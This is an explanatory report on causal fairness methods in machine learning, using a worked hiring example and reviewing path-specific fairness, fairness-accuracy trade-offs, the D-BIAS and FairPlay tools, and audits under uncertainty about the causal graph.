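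Age causes a different problem, because most methods compare one value of the attribute with another, and 50 ages make 1,225 pairs. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) instead uses derivatives, which measure how fast one variable changes as another does. Multiplying the derivatives along a path gives the influence along that path, much like multiplying coefficients in the hiring example. The method requires this product to be zero on every unfair path. On an accepted path, each derivative must match the one in the data, so that the predictor neither weakens nor exaggerates an influence that people consider legitimate.

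This second requirement would rule out the hiring predictor that gives the test a weight of 1.09, because the raters give it a weight of 0.5. Edström and colleagues' definition also rules out cancellation between paths, so the predictor that adds $2A$ would fail because it has a direct effect of +2 and an effect through experience of -2.

Sometimes no predictor can meet both requirements using the recorded data. The hiring group accepted $A \to T \to Y$ and rejected $A \to M \to T \to Y$, but both paths end with $T \to Y$. Keeping the effect along the first path requires a weight of 0.5 on the test, while removing the effect along the second requires a weight of zero. The company has to replace experience with a corrected version and recompute the test score from it, as Chiappa and Gillam do. Where no fair predictor exists, Edström and colleagues' algorithm lets the user choose a compromise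 between the two requirements.

### An admissions policy that nobody prefers

A prediction can satisfy a path-specific constraint and still lead to bad decisions. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that this is almost always the case. Their example is a college that can admit half of its 100,000 simulated applicants. A third of the applicants belong to a racial group with fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities $E$ influence academic preparation $P$, and both influence the test score:

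$$\text{score} = 50 + 4E + 4P + EP + 7U$$

Here $U$ is a noise term. Preparation also influences whether a student graduates. The college sees only race and the test score. It accepts the influence of race through preparation, but not the direct influence of opportunities on the score, which might reflect access to test coaching.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the college can then meet the constraint only by holding a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance. The argument is short:

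1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission, who all have the same race and score. Call their chance $p$.
2. The constraint requires $p$ to equal their average chance if their race had been different along the unfair path. They could then have had any score. An average can equal the highest chance only if every chance in it is equally high, so everyone in the other group has chance $p$.
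3. The chance of any remaining applicant must equal an average over people in the other group, who all have chance $p$. So everyone has chance $p$, which is one half.

The college could easily improve on this lottery by admitting the highest-scoring half of each group. It would take as many students from each group as before, and more of them would graduate.

The general theorem covers decision-makers who agree on how to rank applicants within a group but differ in how much they value diversity. For almost every possible distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies path-specific fairness, there is another feasible policy that all these decision-makers would prefer. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense that exceptions are as rare as a dart hitting one exact point. The theorem also applies to counterfactual fairness and to some definitions based on what would happen to people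 if they were admitted.

The reason is that the efficient policies all set a cutoff for each group and admit everyone above it. A fairness constraint usually changes how applicants rank within a group, so the college rejects some who are more likely to graduate than some it admits.

### How far the result reaches

The lottery depends on the term $EP$ in the equation for the score. This term makes a loss of opportunity lower well-prepared students' scores more than others', so the college cannot tell how many points a particular applicant lost. Without it, the unfair path would lower every disadvantaged applicant's score by 4 points, and the college could satisfy the constraint with cutoffs 4 points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect constant effects to be rare in practice.

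The hiring example is such an exception. Correcting for the unfair paths adds 7 points to every woman's prediction, which doesn't change the order among women or among men. A manager who wanted high ratings and valued hiring a woman as much as 7 extra rating points would make the same choices. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject this correction, though it does give one to reject the averaged predictions of 63 and 65, which discard the order within each group. Before using a corrected model, a company can check how much the correction reorders people within groups and judge whether the changes make sense.

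The lottery also depends on the exact form of the constraint. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply it separately to every combination of race and score, and they assume the college would see the counterfactual score and judge the applicant by it. Kusner and colleagues' procedure is less demanding because it keeps the same noise terms on both sides of the comparison. Nabi and Shpitser constrain an average over a wider group, which also avoids the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues reply that policies under these weaker constraints are typically still worse than some alternative.

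A deeper objection is that the theorem does not cover people who think it wrong to reject a student because of a score lowered by unequal access to coaching, whatever the effect on the number of graduates. Its decision-makers care only about who gets in and who graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to judge a policy by its consequences and include diversity directly in the objective, though they accept that it is hard to estimate those consequences and to find out what people want.

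The alternatives may also be unlawful. A separate cutoff for each racial group uses race openly, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. But many causal corrections also use the sensitive attribute, including all those that helped the applicant above, so they may face the same objection.

### What each path costs

Even if correcting for unfair paths usually increases prediction error, the increase may be much larger for some paths than for others. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measure this path by path, using the excess loss of a constraint, which is the increase in prediction error that the constraint causes. The table gives the excess loss for the hiring example, as mean squared error, after each set of predictions is shifted by a constant so that they are right on average.

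| Predictor | Remaining gap | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' equation | 9 | 0 |
| Test resolving, weights refitted | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Direct effect removed | 6 | 2.25 |
| Test resolving, raters' weights | 4 | 6.25 |
| $A \to Y$ and $A \to M$ unfair, record corrected | 2 | 12.25 |
| $A \to Y$ and $A \to M$ unfair, mediators averaged | 2 | 16.5 |
| All paths removed, record corrected | 0 | 20.25 |

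The averaged predictor leaves the same gap as the corrected one but has 4.25 more units of error, because it ignores each person's own experience and test score. The refitted predictor adds almost no error because it removes almost none of the effect along unfair paths.

The amount that removing an effect adds to the model's prediction loss depends on the order of removal. Removing the direct effect first adds 2.25, and then removing the indirect effect adds another 18. In the opposite order, removing the indirect effect adds 9 and removing the direct effect adds 11.25. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which gives 6.75 for the direct effect and 13.5 for the indirect one. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the average added loss. In this example, the result is 0.44 for both effects, so removing either one narrows the gap by the same amount per unit of added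 loss.

In Plečko and Bareinboim's linear example, the predictor with no direct or indirect effect ignores the mediator. If the hiring company's predictor did the same, the loss from removing the indirect effect would rise to 17.75 and its ratio would fall to 0.34. Removing an indirect effect can therefore seem to cause a large loss because of how the analyst removed it.

For real data, they train a neural network with a penalty for each effect that differs from its target. The target is zero for effects the user wants to remove. For all other effects, it is the value found in the data, which prevents the kind of exaggeration that refitting caused in the hiring example. The software searches for the smallest penalty at which statistical tests on separate data no longer detect a violation. With little data, the tests will miss real violations, so a small company may get a weaker correction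 than it intended.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply this to the 2018 US census data on salaries. Removing the indirect effect of sex increased the error most. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect reduced the pay gap substantially, but removing the direct effect reduced it most relative to the added error. The imagined government team in their example therefore removes only the direct effect. A team that considers the indirect effect unfair would still have to remove it, because whether a path is unfair doesn't depend on how much error its removal adds.

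They conclude from this and two other datasets that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Some earlier researchers found little or no tension, but they often studied equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies. Removing a causal effect is different, because a perfect prediction of a biased outcome reproduces the bias.

For the same reason, extra error is not always a real loss. The hiring company's 12.25 measures disagreement with raters who marked women down, and the company has no reason to want to agree with them about that. Errors in predicting graduation or loan default are different, because they can harm the student or the borrower. To find out how much accuracy its correction really loses, the company would need to compare the predictions with how well people do the job, which it can observe only for the applicants it hired.

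## Changing the graph in an interactive tool

An analyst has to write code to make the corrections in the last two sections. Several research groups have built tools that instead let a person click on an arrow in a causal graph and see what happens when it gets weaker or disappears. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) describes one that covers the whole process, from drawing the graph to downloading corrected data. The tool changes the data that a model learns from, so the user can train any ordinary model afterwards, but it does not correct the records of new applicants.

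### The procedure

1. The user uploads a table, chooses an outcome with two possible values, and marks the columns that contain categories. The PC algorithm proposes a graph, and the software fits a regression of each variable on its direct causes. Thicker arrows have larger coefficients.
2. In the refining stage, the user directs the edges that PC left open, reverses arrows that make no sense, and adds or deletes others. After each change, a bar shows whether the graph fits the data better according to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score of the kind that the GES algorithm uses. The data stay as they are.
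3. The user selects the sensitive attribute and the outcome, and the software lists every path between them.
4. In the debiasing stage, the user deletes the arrows that carry unfair influence or weakens them with a slider. The slider can also strengthen an arrow by up to 100%.
5. The software simulates a new dataset and displays five fairness measures, the accuracy of a model trained on the new data, and how far the new data differ from the old. The user can make more changes or download the result.

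The bar in step 2 is a poor guide to the direction of an arrow. With linear equations and bell-curve noise, graphs that imply the same independences get the same BIC. In the hiring example, reversing the arrow between experience and test score would not move the bar. When Ghai and Mueller directed open edges in the Adult census data, the bar showed a better fit every time. But an open edge has no coefficient in their tool, so directing it either way adds a predictor to the model, and the opposite direction would probably have improved the fit too.

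The user therefore has to supply the direction from what they know. Cohausz et al. (2025), in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, found that algorithms learn more accurate graphs when given the background knowledge that is usually available in fairness problems.

### How the software simulates new data

The software simulates a variable only if the user changed an arrow into it or into one of its direct or indirect causes. It copies all other columns from the original table. For a numeric variable $y$ with direct causes $x_i$, the equation is

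$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i \beta_i x_i + \varepsilon + \sum_i (1-\alpha_i)\,\beta_i r_i$$

The $\beta_i$ are the regression coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is the intercept, although the symbol usually stands for noise. The slider sets the scaling factor $\alpha_i$, which is 1 for an unchanged arrow, 0.65 for one weakened by 35%, 0 for a deleted one and 2 for one at double strength. Each $r_i$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as $x_i$. Weakening an arrow gives less weight to a person's own value of $x_i$ and more to the random draw. Without the random term, deleting a variable's only cause would give everyone the same value for that variable.

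Suppose the hiring company halves the strength of the arrow $A \to M$. Experience becomes $M = 10 - A - r$, where $r$ averages 0.5 if half of the applicants are women. Women now average 8.5 years and men 9.5. The later equations give mean ratings of 57 for women and 64 for men, so the gap falls from 9 points to 7. If the company deletes the arrow, both groups average 9 years, the mean ratings are 58 and 63, and the gap is 5 points.

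The published equation has no noise term, so it discards whatever is particular to a person. The applicant from earlier sections has 9 years of experience, one more than the average woman. After the deletion, her simulated experience is $10 - 2r$, and it would have the same distribution if she had worked for 6 years or for 12. The simulated figure is therefore not an estimate of anything about her, whereas Chiappa and Gillam's correction estimates what her experience would have been without the unfair influence.

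In the last step, the software rescales the new data to keep it close to the original. For a variable with categories, it adjusts the simulated probabilities until roughly as many people fall into each category as before, so that, for example, the number of people who get a job hardly changes. For a numeric variable, it shifts and scales the simulated values to match the original mean and standard deviation.

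This rule for numeric variables can undo part of the correction. The original spread of the ratings includes the difference between women and men. Removing part of that difference makes the ratings less spread out, and stretching them back to their original spread also widens the remaining gap.

### What a model learns from the edited data

The table shows results for the hiring example with equal numbers of women and men and a variance of 1 for $U_Y$. The last column is the gap between women's and men's predicted ratings. These predictions come from a linear model that is trained on the rescaled data without the sex column and then applied to new applicants' real records. D-BIAS accepts only yes-or-no outcomes, so the numeric rating used here goes slightly beyond what the tool does.

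| Arrows changed | Gap in data before rescaling | Gap in data after rescaling | Gap for new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |
| $A \to M$ halved | 7 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| $A \to M$ deleted | 5 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| $A \to Y$ deleted | 6 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| $A \to M$ and $A \to Y$ deleted | 2 | 3.8 | 7.3 |

Halving $A \to M$ widens the gap, partly because the simulation leaves out the noise terms. Without them, the simulated ratings are too close together, and the rescaling stretches them further. If the simulation kept the noise, the rescaled gap would be 8.2 after halving the arrow and 6.4 after deleting it. Ghai and Mueller warn that modelling errors can outweigh the effect of a small change, such as weakening an arrow by 5%.

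The last column shows a more serious problem. Deleting $A \to M$ gives the women in the training data more experience, but it does not change how the raters reward experience, and that is what the model learns. Women who apply later still have 8 years on average. Nabi and Shpitser had the same problem with their constrained models, because new applicants still come from the unfair world.

Deleting $A \to Y$ changes what the model learns, so some of the benefit reaches new applicants. Without rescaling, the gap in the last two rows would be 6 points, the same as after removing $-3A$ from the raters' equation. Correcting each applicant's record for the same two arrows, as Chiappa and Gillam do, leaves a gap of 2 points. That method requires the structural equations for every new applicant, whereas editing the data requires them only once. A company that edits its data should therefore test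 the trained model on real, unedited records before relying on the tool's fairness measures, which are calculated from simulated records.

### Results on three datasets

Ghai and Mueller demonstrated the tool on a random sample of 3,000 people from the Adult census data, where the outcome is an income above $50,000. PC left seven edges undirected, and Ghai and Mueller directed them using their own knowledge. They also reversed the arrows from marital status to sex and from capital gains to education. The refined graph had four paths from sex to income. They deleted the arrows from sex to marital status, to type of employer and to weekly working hours. They kept the arrow from working hours to income because they thought it reasonable that longer hours bring higher pay.

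In the original sample, 31% of men and 12% of women had the higher income. In the new data, the women's share is 21%, and the gap between men and women has fallen from 19 percentage points to 6. The table compares these results with those for an invented hiring dataset and for COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Broward County. "Before" means the original data without the sensitive attribute, and the differences are in percentage points.

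| Measure | Adult (sex) | Hiring (sex) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outcomes | 19.3 → 6.2 | 11.1 → 1.7 | 12.1 → 11.1 |
| Similar people with a different outcome | 17.9% → 4.8% | 19.1% → 12.9% | 33.9% → 2.2% |
| Difference in accuracy | 14.35 → 0.88 | 4.14 → 2.99 | 0.17 → 0.44 |
| Difference in false negative rates | 18.0 → 2.3 | 14.3 → 1.4 | 23.1 → 0.7 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 22.5 → 1.9 | 6.8 → 3.6 | 16.9 → 1.6 |
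| Accuracy | 82% → 75% | 77% → 77% | 67% → 63% |
| Distortion of the data | 12% | 6% | 13% |

Distortion is the average distance between a person's old and new records, on a scale where 0% means that nothing has changed.

Ghai and Mueller describe the loss of accuracy on the Adult data as slight, but, as in the earlier experiments on these data, predicting the lower income for everyone would be about as accurate. The model does still identify some high earners, and accuracy is an awkward standard here because the tool measures it against the original, unequal incomes. Still, the 7-point loss is over a third of the difference between the two groups' original outcomes, and a company would want to know whose predictions got worse.

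#### The hiring data

Ghai and Mueller generated the hiring dataset of 4,000 fictional candidates for a software job, so they know the true graph. In that graph, scholastic aptitude is a hidden common cause of test scores and college grades, and because it was hidden, PC wrongly drew an edge between the two. In the dataset, 26% of the men and 15% of the women got the job. Deleting the direct arrow from sex to the job narrowed this 11-point gap to 6 points. Deleting the arrow from sex to college major removed most of the rest.

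Every fairness measure improved, and accuracy stayed at 77%. However, a model that rejected every candidate would be right about 78% of the time, so maintaining 77% accuracy is not impressive.

The second deletion raised the number of women with a computer science degree from 135 to 389 and cut the number of men from 799 to 545, but no actual candidate changed subject. Future female candidates will still mostly have other degrees, and a model trained on the edited data will still favor computer science. An employer that thinks this preference is unfair has to change the arrow from major to job. If it thinks the preference is justified, it can learn little from the improvement in the simulated data about the women it will reject.

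#### The COMPAS data

On the COMPAS data, Ghai and Mueller deleted the arrows from race to prior offences and to the degree of the charge, but the difference in outcomes hardly changed. Age may be the reason. The White defendants in the data are older on average than the Black defendants, and PC drew an arrow between age and race. Ghai and Mueller attributed this arrow to sampling bias and deleted it in the refining stage, which does not alter the data. The groups therefore still differ in age, and if age influences the simulated outcome, a gap remains. This gap is a spurious effect in the terms of this report, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

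The difference in accuracy between the groups rose from 0.17 points to 0.44, a change too small to matter. The large improvements in the other measures are more suspect. Reoffending comes after the variables that the user edited, so the software simulates it too, and assigns each person whichever outcome is more likely given its direct causes. This removes much of the chance from the data, so people with similar records nearly always have the same outcome, whether or not anyone has treated them more fairly. If the tool measures false positives and negatives against these simulated outcomes, both groups' error rates would fall towards zero, and so would the difference between them.

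### The user study

Ghai and Mueller asked ten volunteers (eight graduate students and two software engineers) to use D-BIAS and a mock automated tool, in random order. Most had studied computer science, and most had no background in fairness research. The mock tool had no causal graph. The user pressed a button and, after a short artificial delay, saw the same results that D-BIAS gives when all the unfair arrows have been deleted. Any difference in the ratings therefore came from the experience of using the tools.

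The participants rated D-BIAS higher for trust, interpretability and accountability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. These differences were all statistically significant. All ten participants also completed five set tasks, such as directing edges and finding proxies, with a moderator available to help.

Ten people are enough to detect a large and consistent difference in ratings, and it is believable that a graph takes more effort than a button but gives more sense of control. The study is much weaker evidence for anything beyond that. The accountability questions asked how far the result was due to the participant's input or to the system, and someone who has only pressed a button can hardly attribute much of the result to their own input. Greater trust is only an advantage if the tool deserves it. Nobody compared the participants' choices of unfair arrows with one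 another, and the study included no recruiters or job applicants.

### How a user can make things worse

The slider can strengthen an arrow as well as weaken it. On the Adult data, Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the arrows from sex to marital status and from marital status to income. In the resulting dataset, 1% of women and 38% of men had the higher income. In the hiring data, doubling the arrows from sex to job and from sex to major widened the gap from 11 points to 27. A user can also do harm by leaving an unfair arrow unchanged. Two of the ten volunteers mentioned the risk that a user might be biased.

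Their answer is to choose the user responsibly and to check the log, which highlights the arrows the user changed. The log would expose anyone who doubled the arrow from sex to job, but other harmful edits can look legitimate. Ghai and Mueller suggest that an employer who wants more experienced staff could strengthen the arrow from work experience to job. If the hiring company doubled $M \to Y$ for this reason, women's mean rating would fall to 55 and men's would rise to 66 before rescaling. The gap would grow from 9 points to 11 even though nobody had changed an arrow leading out of sex. A reviewer would have to check how every edit affects the gap, including edits made for business reasons.

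#### Sex and marital status

Well-meant edits can also be questionable. Most men in the Adult sample are married and most women are single, which Ghai and Mueller call sampling bias. The sample does differ from the whole population, in which about as many women as men are married. But the dataset covers only people in paid work, and in 1994 married women were less likely than married men to have a job, so the pattern may well be accurate for that group.

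Even if the link between sex and marital status comes from a flawed sample, deleting the arrow is an odd way to correct it. The sample still contains 2,105 men and 895 women, and the software now assigns marital status without regard to sex. Married people in these data are more likely to have high incomes, so part of the rise in women's simulated incomes comes from recording more of them as married. Ghai and Mueller also attributed the arrow between age and race in the COMPAS data to the sample, but they left those data unchanged.

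Chiappa and Gillam also removed the influence of sex through marital status because they considered it unfair. That is a moral judgement, which the company's group would have to accept or reject. "Sampling bias" is a factual claim that an analyst can check against population figures. Users should have to say whether their reason for a deletion is moral or factual.

#### Accepting what the software drew

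A user may also accept a wrong graph because software produced it. In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, Ghai (2023) reports an experiment in which 36 people judged whether someone's income was above a threshold. Some saw only a model's prediction, and others also saw how much each feature contributed to it. Among people who were poor at the task, those shown the explanation were more inclined to agree with wrong predictions. People who were good at the task made better judgements with the explanation. Each condition had only 12 people, and none saw a causal graph, but D-BIAS also starts by showing the user an algorithm's answer. A company could reduce the risk by asking its recruiters to draw their own graph first.

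### Editing the graph as a group

Several users with different interests might limit the influence of one biased user. *FairPlay* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns D-BIAS into a game for five players. They take turns changing the strength of arrows, and charts show how each change affects the candidates that a player cares about. The game ends when all five accept the result. Players cannot add, remove or reverse arrows, though they can reduce an arrow's strength to zero.

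Four groups of five volunteers played with the invented hiring data. In the first three groups, the researchers assigned each player a role with fixed preferences. The players in the fourth had work experience in the roles and chose their own preferences. Every group reached agreement in two to five rounds and sharply weakened the arrows leading out of age, race and sex. The final strengths differed between groups, so the data a company got would depend on who took part.

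A model's accuracy fell from 76% to 69% in one group and to 63% in the other three. Behzad and colleagues had hidden the accuracy figures from the players to avoid overwhelming them, so the agreements are hard to interpret as a considered trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Some players weakened arrows out of sensitive attributes whatever the charts showed, because they thought those influences were wrong. Others strengthened or weakened arrows until their preferred candidates did well. The hiring company tried to avoid this second approach, which is bargaining over results, by having its group label the paths before seeing their sizes.

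Behzad and colleagues treat all players as equals and regard the choice of sensitive variables as a matter of user preference. In the first three groups, for example, the manager's assigned preferences were for men, White candidates and people over 42. The first two preferences would be illegal in a real company, and agreement among the players would not make them acceptable. The other roles were the employer, coworkers, a hiring agency and a union representative, and nobody played an applicant.

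### Tools for finding bias

Some tools show a causal graph but leave the correction to other software. The best-studied is Silva (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2020), which is unrelated to the researcher Silva mentioned in earlier sections. It combines a graph drawn by an algorithm with a table of the data and charts of five fairness measures for three types of model. The user marks attributes as sensitive, compares different sets of attributes, and follows the graph's arrows to work out where a disparity comes from.

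Thirty students used both Silva and AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit that reports fairness measures without a graph. They looked for bias in the Adult data with one tool and in the Berkeley admissions data with the other. Yan and colleagues scored their answers with an F-score, which is high when someone finds most of the biased attributes and names few unbiased ones. The average was 0.63 with Silva and 0.35 with the IBM toolkit. Experience with machine learning made no detectable difference.

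This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating because it measures what people found. But the scoring needs a correct answer, and Yan and colleagues treated it as established that the Berkeley admissions contain no bias by sex. As the first section explained, those data cannot settle whether the committees were biased, and people disagree about whether the path through department is fair. A student who argued well that it is unfair would have lost marks.

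Two participants asked for help with what to do after finding a bias. D-BIAS provides that help, but a tool that only diagnoses bias can't be used to produce a worse dataset. After the diagnosis, the company can choose a correction that also works for new applicants.

Silva is an exploratory tool. A follow-up study, *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021), found that exploratory tools led people to form and test more hypotheses. Tools that recommended an answer were quicker and left people satisfied, but showed them less of the relevant information.

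#### Studies with the people affected

Most of the participants so far were students. More recent studies include people closer to the decisions, though the tools give users less control over the graph. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave 26 people without AI expertise a tool for assessing credit ratings. It displayed causal graphs of the data that participants could not edit. The participants wanted to protect features well beyond those covered by law, which suggests that a tool should let its users choose the sensitive attribute. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) describes a prototype that lets ordinary users change the weight a loan model gives each feature. These changes apply directly to the next applicant, unlike edits to the training data.

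In another of these studies, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard for a system that matches job seekers with vacancies. They recruited 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. One page of the dashboard has a graph with arrows between seven attributes and a measure of how well a candidate fits a vacancy. Users can object to an arrow, but this changes nothing elsewhere in the tool. The thickness of an arrow shows the strength of a correlation, so the page may also encourage people to infer causation from correlation.

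Asked to name the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice, 42 of the 70 participants answered correctly. Only ten used the graph for its intended task, finding out what else might have influenced a bias. Sixteen called the graph the least helpful part of the dashboard, and seven called it the most helpful. Of those seven, two could not interpret it correctly and only two had used it for its intended task. Five people who said the graph was hard to interpret still interpreted it correctly.

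Participants' confidence in their understanding of the dashboard was only weakly related to their test scores, and more strongly related to how familiar they already were with fairness measures. The median test score after using the dashboard was 43%. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants averaged 89% on a questionnaire about AI fairness, so scores probably depend a lot on the questions and the preparation. That study recommends letting affected people adjust the relationships between features through a causal graph.

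Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short comprehension questions into such tools. The hiring company could usefully ask each member of its group what will happen to the next woman who applies if they delete the arrow from sex to experience. Someone who expects her rating to rise has misunderstood what the edit does.

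## Checking whether the verdict survives a different graph

The applicant's corrected rating of 66 depends on an arrow from experience to test score. Suppose that the arrow points the other way, so that test scores influence experience. Refitting the equations to the same data gives

$$T = 70 - 8A + V_T$$

$$M = -18 + 1.2A + 0.4T + V_M$$

where $V_T$ and $V_M$ are the new noise terms. The rating equation stays the same. If the original noise follows a bell curve, the new noise terms are independent too, and the new equations fit exactly as well as the old ones, however many applicants the company has.

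The applicant has 9 years of experience and a test score of 66, so her $V_T$ is 4 and her $V_M$ is $-0.6$. Removing the whole effect of sex gives her a score of 74, 11 years of experience and a rating of 68, as before. But if the analyst changes $A$ only on the arrows $A \to Y$ and $A \to M$, her score stays at 66 and her experience becomes $-18 + 26.4 - 0.6 = 7.8$ years. This is 1.2 years less than she actually has, although the correction was meant to make up for lost experience. Her rating is then $20 + 7.8 + 33 = 60.8$.

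| Path | Effect if $M \to T$ | Effect if $T \to M$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A \to Y$ | -3 | -3 |
| $A \to M \to Y$ | -2 | +1.2 |
| $A \to T \to Y$ | -2 | -4 |
| Through both mediators | -2 | -3.2 |
| Total | -9 | -9 |
| Unfair by the group's labels | -7 | -1.8 |

The full correction depends only on the average differences between women and men. Women have 2 years less experience and score 8 points lower. Nothing in either graph causes sex, so each difference is entirely an effect of sex, whichever mediator comes first. Because the equations are linear, the correction adds 2 years and 8 points to her record under both graphs.

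The path-specific correction requires the effect of the single arrow $A \to M$, which is the difference in experience between women and men who are alike in everything else that influences experience. In the original graph, nothing else influences experience, and women have 2 years less than men. In the reversed graph, the test score also influences experience, and women have 1.2 years more than men with the same score.

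The company can rule out the reversed arrow because its applicants gained their experience before they took the test. It couldn't if the test were a licensing exam that people take at the start of their careers, since a high score might get someone hired sooner. It would then have to choose between adding 7 points to women's ratings and adding 1.8, and the data would fit both choices.

### Three algorithms and one income dataset

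In October 2026, Zanna and colleagues published a comparison of three discovery algorithms on the Adult census data. They looked for paths from sex, race, age and marital status to income, and counted a path only if the algorithm had directed every edge on it.

PC drew a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, through marital status, household role, type of employer and weekly hours. GES drew far fewer arrows, with a direct one from sex to income but no directed path from race to income. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, left most of the paths unresolved. The only one it fully directed ran from marital status to income.

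GES found no directed path from race to income among the variables in this dataset. An auditor who ran only GES could not conclude from this that race does not affect income. The data have no columns for inherited wealth or discrimination by employers, so no algorithm could draw a path through either.

The three results disagree less than they seem to. An unresolved edge in FCI's graph is compatible with an arrow in PC's, and both PC and GES found the direct arrow from sex. An auditor could also orient some of the unresolved edges by forbidding arrows into sex and race. Zanna and colleagues do not argue the three graphs are equally credible, and they calculated no effects from them. The heart-failure study is better evidence that the choice of graph can change an estimate, although its estimates were very imprecise.

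### Which doubts data can reduce

Zanna and colleagues warn against confusing three sources of doubt: whether there are hidden causes, which way the arrows point, and whether a path is legitimate. All three arise at the hiring company.

| Doubt | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden causes | Does motivation raise both experience and ratings? | Recording motivation, or running an experiment |
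| Arrow direction | Does experience raise test scores, or the reverse? | Dates, an experiment, or sometimes the shape of the noise |
| Legitimacy | May the company reward experience that women had less chance to gain? | Discussion and a decision, which data can inform but not replace |

More applicants with the same four columns would help very little. The company could learn more from an experiment in which its raters score invented applications with randomly assigned sex, experience and test scores. Motivation cannot influence a randomly assigned number, so the experiment would measure the direct penalty even if nobody recorded motivation. It would not show why real women have less experience.

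Most of the technical methods below address only one of these doubts, so a company has to know which doubt it has before choosing a method.

### When some arrows have no direction

A discovery algorithm often leaves several edges undirected, so its output allows more than one graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort the variables by whether the sensitive attribute influences them in all of these graphs, in only some, or in none. A predictor that uses only variables from the "none" group is counterfactually fair whichever of those graphs is true.

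They also prove that if nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, the "some" group is empty. The analyst then knows which variables the attribute influences, even if many other edges have no direction. In the hiring example, sex influences both experience and test score whichever way the arrow between them points, so this approach leaves the company with no variables to use.

Zuo and colleagues tried the method on the records of 395 school students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and the average grade as the outcome. They built the graph with GES, adding the rule that nothing causes sex. In this graph, sex influenced only study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. The table shows the typical prediction error and how much a prediction changed, on average, when the researchers changed a student's sex.

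| Model | Prediction error (RMSE) | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 3.49 | 0.76 |
| All except sex | 3.48 | 0.25 |
| Only variables sex does not influence | 3.51 | 0 |

Making the model fair barely worsened its predictions here, but that result depends on the graph. With 395 students, GES could easily have missed a weak arrow from sex to another variable, and the "fair" model would then use that variable freely. Training with a fairness penalty has the same weakness. As Ma and colleagues show, a penalty calculated from a wrong graph may put no limit on the weight of a variable that carries the bias.

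Some sensitive attributes do have causes. Birthplace may influence religion, for example, and Zuo and colleagues suggest that birthplace should then count as sensitive too. If the "some" group contains any variables, a company can leave them out to be safe or keep them for accuracy. In simulations with 20 variables and 40 arrows, leaving them out gave an error of 0.95 and no unfairness. Keeping them reduced the error to 0.82, but changing the sensitive attribute then moved the predictions by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.20 for a model that used every variable. The uncertain variables therefore added little unfairness on average, although a particular one could add more.

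In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep all the variables and limit the worst case instead. Their method takes each set of variables that the sensitive attribute might influence, calculates the counterfactual prediction for that set, and records the highest and lowest results. It then adjusts the model's decisions so that even these extremes differ from the actual prediction by no more than a chosen amount, usually 5 percentage points. The method needs to learn only the part of the graph around the sensitive attribute, so mistakes elsewhere affect the result less.

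The bounds can be wide. Su and colleagues calculated them for four subgroups in an artificial dataset where the true effects were known, and all four ranges contained the true effect. For one subgroup, changing the attribute raised the predicted probability by 21 points, but the range ran from -2 to +23. Three of the four ranges included zero, so in those subgroups an auditor could not have determined which group the model favoured.

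On the Adult data, the method reduced the measured unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043 and accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. As with earlier corrections on these data, predicting the lower income for everyone would be about as accurate as the corrected model and would treat women and men identically, so the corrected model is hard to recommend. The fairness figure is also optimistic. Nobody knows the true graph for these data, so Su and colleagues picked one at random from those that PC's output allowed, and the test could not show what happens when that output is wrong.

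Another way to reduce the number of uncertain arrows is to draw fewer of them. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses a graph over clusters of variables, which is easier to estimate than one over single variables. If experience and test score were in one cluster, the company would not need to know which influences the other. But it would also lose the distinction its group made between $A \to M$ and $A \to T$.

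### Putting an interval on the audit

An ordinary confidence interval shows how much a result might vary with a different sample, but it assumes the graph is correct. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) calculate an interval that also reflects uncertainty about the graph.

1. The analyst writes down rules, such as "race comes before prior offences", without drawing a whole graph.
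2. The software resamples the data, usually 100 times, and runs a discovery algorithm on each resample under these rules.
3. It lists every fully directed graph that each output allows and fits structural equations to it.
4. For each graph, it calculates everyone's counterfactual record and counts how many of the model's decisions would change.
5. It reports the average of these counts and the range that covers 95% of the graphs.

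They tested this on 1,000 artificial records with a sensitive attribute and two other features. The table gives the share of a logistic regression's negative predictions that would have become positive if the person had belonged to the other group.

| Rules | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% to 60% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 58% | 50% to 67% |
| The attribute has no arrow to the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

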